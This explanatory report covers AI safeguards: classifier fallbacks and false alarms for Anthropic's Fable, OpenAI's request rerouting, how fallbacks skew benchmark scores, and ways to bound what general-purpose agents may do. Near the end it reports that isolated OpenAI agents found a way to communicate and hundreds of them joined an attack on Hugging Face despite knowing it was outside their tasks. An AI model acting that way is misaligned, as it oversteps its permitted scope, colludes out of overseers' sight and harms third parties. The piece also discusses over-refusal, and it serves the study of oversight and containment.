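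*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports complaints about false alarms that blocked harmless requests and stopped sessions in the middle of a task. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards' interventions.

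Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1, released on September 1, averaged 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its coding tool, Claude Code, than Fable 5 did with its previous safeguards, according to The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs*. Anthropic acknowledged that the new safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. Fable 5.2, the November version, keeps the same routing for cybersecurity and biology.

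None of these figures is a false-alarm rate. At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK took this for a false-positive rate of roughly 5% and said that legitimate security prompts had triggered the fallback far more often in testing. Anthropic's average and the practitioner's observation can both be right. For example, if 4% of all sessions involved security work and half of those triggered the fallback, they would add only two percentage points to the average.

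Anthropic's announcements and help pages don't state what share of flagged requests was harmless, either overall or by subject. If misuse is rare, most flagged requests were probably harmless, just as most alarms about any rare event are false. The billing rules give indirect evidence about which subjects have more false positives. Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, but only in the categories where it measures the fewest false positives, and these don't include cybersecurity.

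Evidence about how often the classifiers miss harmful requests comes mainly from attempts to break the safeguards. Before launch, a paid search for flaws found no universal bypass in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test. An outside partner sent Fable harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, and Fable complied with none of them. These results suggest that the classifiers catch most straightforward misuse, but they don't show how much gets through in ordinary service, where nobody labels the requests.

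### OpenAI's rerouting of coding requests

OpenAI introduced its version in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex. This coding model was the first that OpenAI classified as "High" in cybersecurity capability under its own safety framework. Automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes two weaknesses of the early system. At first, notices of rerouting appeared only in a test version of the command-line tool, with other versions due to follow within days. Until then, other users could lose the model they had selected without notice, although API logs recorded which model responded. The checks applied to accounts as well as single requests, so a developer whose account was flagged by mistake might lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex for unrelated work too.

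Users could regain access by verifying their identity through a program called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates the reason for this with a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a developer who wants to fix them or from someone planning to exploit them.

OpenAI acknowledged that it might occasionally flag legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity, and expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic". It didn't state in its guidance how many users it wrongly flagged. A small share of all traffic could still come from a large share of the developers who work on security.

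OpenAI later changed the handover. For certain GPT-5.6 models, a suspicious request triggers an additional check. While waiting, the user can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. If the answer passes the check, the original model delivers it. Otherwise, the user sees a message that the content can't be shown. OpenAI says this control will not switch models without telling the user.

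The new design makes a false alarm less disruptive, since a legitimate user who waits gets the full answer. It also lets the user choose between speed and ability. But there are still account-level checks. After many requests from an account are flagged for cybersecurity or biology, the extra check can run on all of that account's requests for a time, including those about other subjects.

### Routing to a stronger model

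In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected. The company said it would do this because its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

This is closer to run-time assurance, because the danger is a bad answer from the first model and the fallback is supposed to give a better one. But it isn't the Simplex design, because nobody has proved that the fallback, a reasoning model, responds safely to a person in crisis.

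A monitor's errors also have different consequences in the two designs. If OpenAI's monitor wrongly detects distress, the user gets a slower answer, perhaps in a style she didn't choose, from a model that is at least as capable. If it misses real distress, a vulnerable person is left with the less reliable model. If Fable's monitor wrongly detects a cyberattack, the user gets a less capable model for the rest of the conversation, and if it misses a real one, the attacker gets the more powerful model.

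Both kinds of switch raise the question of how users find out that the model has changed. When OpenAI began routing sensitive conversations, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, said that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. Anthropic labels every switched answer, so users don't have to ask about a change they may have no reason to suspect.

### Which model did the evaluators test?

Fallbacks complicate comparisons of AI models, because a test of "Fable 5" may include answers from Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how several testers dealt with this in June 2026. Through the API, a flagged question produced a refusal unless the tester had configured a fallback. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 answered flagged questions automatically, and the software recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

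Vals AI, an independent testing company, scored Fable in two ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% (2nd place) when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused, and 55.56% (94th place) when every refusal counted as a failure. Opus 4.8 therefore supplied about two-fifths of the correct answers in the higher score. On Vals AI's overall index, which contains few flagged questions, the two methods gave 75.14% and 74.92%.

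The higher GPQA score measures what a user would receive with the fallback switched on, and the lower one measures what the API returns without a fallback. Neither measures what Fable itself can do in science. A developer choosing a model for a chemistry course would need to know which setup produced a published score.

Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, reported a single Intelligence Index score that combined tasks Fable completed alone with the roughly 8% that fell back. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, reported the two groups separately. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over some or all of the work. The gap doesn't show how much the handover lowered the pass rate, because the flagged tasks mostly differed in subject and may have been harder. To measure that effect, testers would have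 to run Fable on the flagged tasks without its classifiers, which the public can't do.

The ARC Prize Foundation didn't run its verified tests on Fable because it was unwilling to expose its secret questions. Anthropic required all Fable traffic to be stored for 30 days so that it could detect misuse across many requests. This safeguard prevented the evaluation even though the test consists of abstract puzzles unrelated to weapons.

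Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), now records which model produced each answer and counts the fallbacks in each test. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that a refusal normally scores zero, so it looks the same as a genuine failure. Testers can set Inspect to report refusals as errors instead.

Companies' own scores need the same care. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports most benchmark results with the safeguards on. For cybersecurity and protein design, it gives the scores of the restricted Mythos 5.2, so those numbers don't describe what an ordinary Fable user receives. A correctly labeled score can also become outdated without a new model, because Anthropic can change the classifiers at any time. After the August update, for example, Fable 5 itself would have answered many biology questions that had gone to Opus in June. To repeat an earlier result, a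 tester therefore needs the model's name, the date and the fallback settings.

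## Whether a general-purpose model can be given a domain at all

The refund agent has a domain because a bank chose one job for it. The model inside the agent has no single job, and other customers may use it to write software or summarize lab results. A skeptic could say that a profile for one narrow agent avoids the hard case, the general-purpose model itself. Four features of general-purpose models make a domain difficult to write or enforce, and each can be at least partly addressed.

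### Four arguments against a domain

Open-ended language has no finite list of attributes. The drone's engineers could list light, wind and height, but what matters in a message to the refund agent may be who is writing, what she leaves out or whether someone is pressuring her. Engineers faced this difficulty before language models, because they often choose machine learning for tasks they can't fully specify.

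But a domain only has to describe what it includes. The bank can list duplicate charges and overdraft fees and send all other messages to its staff. That rule is short, although applying it still requires interpretation. The argument is stronger against a general assistant, whose domain would be something like "any harmless request". Its developer would have to list the harmful requests instead, and that list is endless too.

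A general-purpose model told to do one job keeps its other abilities. The drone's detector can only find people, but the refund agent's model can draft a contract or give medical advice. Khlaaf notes that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns, so engineers can't work out its abilities from the design. Training a model to refuse other tasks has only partly worked in experiments. However, many ordinary machines can also do more than their domain allows. A delivery van may be able to reach 100 mph, but a speed limiter stops it from going that fast. Similarly, the agent's knowledge of wire transfers is harmless to the bank if the agent has no way to make one. Restricting the agent's actions doesn't prevent harm from what it says, such as bad medical advice.

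An agent's domain can also change after someone writes it down. Hsu and colleagues warn that a bounded deployment can become unbounded "without any explicit institutional decision". For example, the bank's technology team might add a search tool to a shared catalog in April and switch on memory in May, and customers might start sending their own AI assistants to claim refunds in June, all without anyone editing the refund agent's written domain. Voiding the profile after each change is sensible, but someone has to notice the change first. At the payments company Stripe, a single agent service connects to more than a thousand skills and tools. A thousand tools form 499,500 pairs, too many to test by hand.

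Finally, the most capable model may have no fallback more competent than itself. Claude Fable can hand some requests to a weaker model because Anthropic wants to withhold help from people who might misuse it. But if Fable can't solve a problem, a weaker model usually can't either, and a person may not be able to tell whether Fable's answer is right. A less competent fallback can still prevent harm by stopping the work, since putting a refund on hold takes no skill. This fails when stopping is itself harmful and nobody can check the work in time. If an agent is defending the bank's network against a fast attack, for example, switching it off would leave the network undefended, and its human colleagues might need hours to understand what it was doing.

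### Scoping the deployment

Khlaaf proposes assessing each use of a model instead of the model by itself. Her precedent is type certification, in which an aviation authority approves a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. No authority has a standard procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. She argues that, similarly, nobody has to evaluate a general model on every conceivable task before assessing it for one. Each intended use needs its own risk assessment, even if two uses share a risk, because the causes and consequences may differ. For example, an invented fact might cost a bank customer $40 but lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong dose.

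The profiles that Hsu and colleagues propose also describe deployments, and several profiles could reuse the same evidence about a capability. Each deployed combination still needs its own profile, because the setting and the way the capabilities work together can change how the agent fails.

The analogy with aircraft is weaker in one respect, because engineers can predict much of an aircraft's behavior from its design, but a model's design doesn't determine what the model will do. Approving a model for one use therefore doesn't establish what else it might do with the access it needs for that use.

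The number of assessments is also a problem. Hsu and colleagues cite the US bank BNY, which reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents. If each employee built one agent and each assessment took a day, a single assessor would need about 80 years. Scoping the deployment doesn't help when a product is sold as a general assistant, because the deployment is then as general as the model.

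### Purpose and generality in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act combines both views of a model. Much of how it regulates AI systems depends on their "intended purpose", defined as the use that the provider (roughly, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". This definition of purpose is broader than the everyday one and covers part of what engineers put in a domain. According to CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, the concept comes from product safety law and fits general-purpose systems badly, since they have no specific purpose.

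The Act therefore treats general-purpose models as a separate category. Lawmakers added them after the first draft, as generative AI spread, according to the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. A company can thus have duties for a model before anyone has chosen a use for it, and further duties apply to the systems that people build with the model.

The distinction matters when a deployer repurposes a system. Suppose a bank buys a general office assistant and starts using it to assess people's creditworthiness, which the Act treats as a high-risk use. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, which follows the text of the law as of July 27, 2026, a deployer that changes a system's purpose in this way becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. The original provider no longer has those duties for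 that system, but it must cooperate and supply the necessary information and reasonably expected technical access. *Article 25* explicitly includes general-purpose systems.

A different test applies if the bank modifies the model, for example by training it further on old loan files. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that, under the European Commission's guidance of July 2025, the bank becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Even then, its duties as a model provider cover only the modification. The bank could therefore be the provider of a high-risk credit system without being the provider of the model inside it.

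This is close to Khlaaf's position, because the main duties for a risky use fall on whoever chose that use. The rule gives a bank a reason to write down what its agents are for and to watch for changes, but it doesn't provide a way to detect them. If loan officers gradually come to rely on an assistant's summaries when deciding on applications, the assistant's purpose may have changed without anyone at the bank deciding to change it.

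### Bounding actions instead of requests

Several large financial firms, including Stripe, BNY and JPMorgan, now run platforms on which employees build their own agents. Hsu and colleagues call the domain of such a platform "open by construction", because employees keep creating agents and each session can use a different set of tools. A single ordinary profile for the platform would be too broad to limit anything, while separate profiles for each agent would miss the faults that agents share. For example, if a template for login credentials grants too much access, every agent built from it has the same fault, but none of their profiles shows it.

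They therefore propose a Platform Baseline Profile, which sets a ceiling on what any agent on the platform can do. The claim has three parts, which must hold for every session s:

- autonomy(s) ≤ the stated tier, unless the session passes a defined approval gate
- actions(s) ⊆ the permitted classes of action
- data(s) ⊆ the data that session s has authority to reach

The software must make all other classes of action unavailable, because a policy forbidding them isn't enough. With this approach, nobody has to list the possible requests. Suppose a bank's platform allows agents only to read, analyze, draft, recommend and write internal records. If an employee built an agent for a task nobody had foreseen, such as planning office moves, the agent still couldn't make payments.

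Hsu and colleagues require six properties of the platform. The right-hand column gives an invented example of what each one helps to prevent.

| Property | Problem it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| A maximum level of autonomy, enforced in software | An employee lets a new agent act without the required approval |
| A closed list of tools, with versions and admission standards | An agent picks up a tool that nobody has reviewed |
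| A permanent record of what each session could do | After an incident, investigators can't tell which limits applied |
| Technical separation of data | An agent working for one customer reads another's account |
| Version control over the technical components | Nobody knows which configuration the bank tested |
| A map of which profiles depend on which components | The bank updates a tool and doesn't know which agents to retest |

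The claim covers every session, so a single counterexample disproves it. Testing alone can't establish it, because even thousands of sessions without a breach can't rule out a low breach rate. On a platform with 100,000 sessions a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 100 breaches a day. The assurance therefore has to come mainly from the design of the software that controls the platform, while testers try to break that software.

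Each agent's profile refers to the platform's profile and becomes void if the platform's does. A breach of the ceiling would therefore void every agent's profile at once. This would be disruptive, but those profiles all relied on a limit that did not hold.

An action limit can fail if the running system doesn't enforce it. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents joined even though they recognized that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks.

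Hsu and colleagues state that the platform's profile covers containment but does not cover the quality of an agent's work. Even if the permission ceiling worked perfectly, an agent allowed only to draft letters could still draft one with ruinous mortgage advice. A general chatbot's main action is to produce text, so much of the harm it could do lies within its permitted actions.

### Relying on judgment where rules run out

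Developers can also train a model to act sensibly in situations that no rule covers. OpenAI takes this approach in the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

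In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes passages from OpenAI's Model Spec that warn against two opposite errors. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases people did not anticipate, where they most need its abilities. A model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. Under the Spec, the model should raise what the user may have overlooked and let them decide. For example, it can suggest that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision.

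Rules still have a large role. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz thinks the new Model Spec is similar to the old one in practice and more rule-based than Anthropic's equivalent document for Claude.

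*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, favors judgment more strongly. It argues that rules often fail to anticipate situations, and that teaching a model a narrow rule can have broad side effects. A model that must always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping. If this is right, training the refund agent to give a stock refusal to every unfamiliar request could also make it less helpful with legitimate refunds. Askell and Carlsmith present this as their current understanding, without experimental results.

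Askell and Carlsmith also acknowledge that relying on a model's judgment makes its behavior less predictable, less transparent and harder to evaluate. They prefer firm rules when errors would have severe consequences, when the model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would encourage manipulation.

The refund agent shows why software limits and the agent's own judgment are both useful. Its payment tool sends refunds only to the account that was charged. Suppose a customer writes that her former husband now controls that account. An agent that follows the rule literally will pay him, while one with good judgment will stop and ask an employee. But if the agent could also choose a new account, a thief could tell the same story and collect the money. The bank can therefore safely give the agent more freedom to stop or ask than to exceed its limits. Too much caution takes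 some staff time, but the software will still block a payment it doesn't allow, even if a customer deceives the agent.

### Why judgment is harder to test

Anyone can check whether a payment exceeded $200, but to test judgment, someone has to invent situations and decide what a good response would be, and reasonable people may disagree. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company's written rules should be clear enough that one reader can write an answer that another recognizes as clearly allowed or not. It accepts that some borderline cases will need judgment, and a domain is often least clear in those cases. Mowshowitz criticizes many of the new Spec's examples for having obvious answers, which don't teach a reader or a model what to do in a hard case.

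Good test results may also fail to carry over to new situations because, as OpenAI explains, a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons. OpenAI's public tests use a small number of examples to cover as much of the Spec as possible. They can reveal that a model has misunderstood a principle, but they are weak evidence of how it will behave in situations nobody has imagined, which are the main reason for relying on judgment.

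Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the October Spec. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should publish how closely their models follow such documents and how they ensure it. This information would help a bank choose a model, although an average score might hide poor performance on the kinds of cases the bank handles.

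Relying on the model's judgment also removes the independence that makes run-time assurance attractive, because the untrusted component becomes its own monitor. An error that causes the model to misinterpret a request can also cause it to classify the request as in scope. The model's judgment can catch cases that a separate monitor misses, but it can't replace that monitor.

### Limits of principle and limits of engineering

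Some of these limits would remain however capable models became, because people have to decide what an agent is for, and a better model can't discover the answer. OpenAI similarly writes that intelligence alone doesn't determine which tradeoffs to make between values. For example, the bank needs a policy on whether to refund an overdraft fee to a customer who forgot to check her balance. A more capable model could point out that the policy is missing, but someone at the bank would still have to choose one.

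Missing information is also a limit in principle, as when a thief sends a bank a message that looks just like a genuine customer's. The bank can ask for more evidence, such as a call to a known phone number, and this may settle the case. But it doesn't remove the limit, because the thief may have stolen the phone as well.

A finite set of tests also can't prove that a model will behave well on every possible request. The proof that the refund agent can't exceed its $200 limit avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the request's content. No similar proof exists for "gives good advice", and it is hard to see how anyone could write one without first defining good advice for every situation.

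Only some tasks inherently lack a competent fallback. If stopping is harmful and checking the work is as hard as doing it, a weaker fallback can't guarantee safety, whichever model does the work. For other tasks, engineers can often redesign the task. For example, they could divide the network-defense agent's work into small reversible steps, or prepare a safe reduced service that the bank can run during an attack.

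Most of the other problems come from the limits of current engineering. Better training may remove unwanted abilities more reliably. A bank that can't wait for that could use a smaller model that never had those abilities, if the model understands customers well enough. A company can stop an agent's domain from drifting by fixing its tools and memory and retesting it after every change, but this gives up some of the flexibility that made a general-purpose model attractive. The failed isolation in July 2026 was also an engineering problem, because a company can in principle keep its agents apart.
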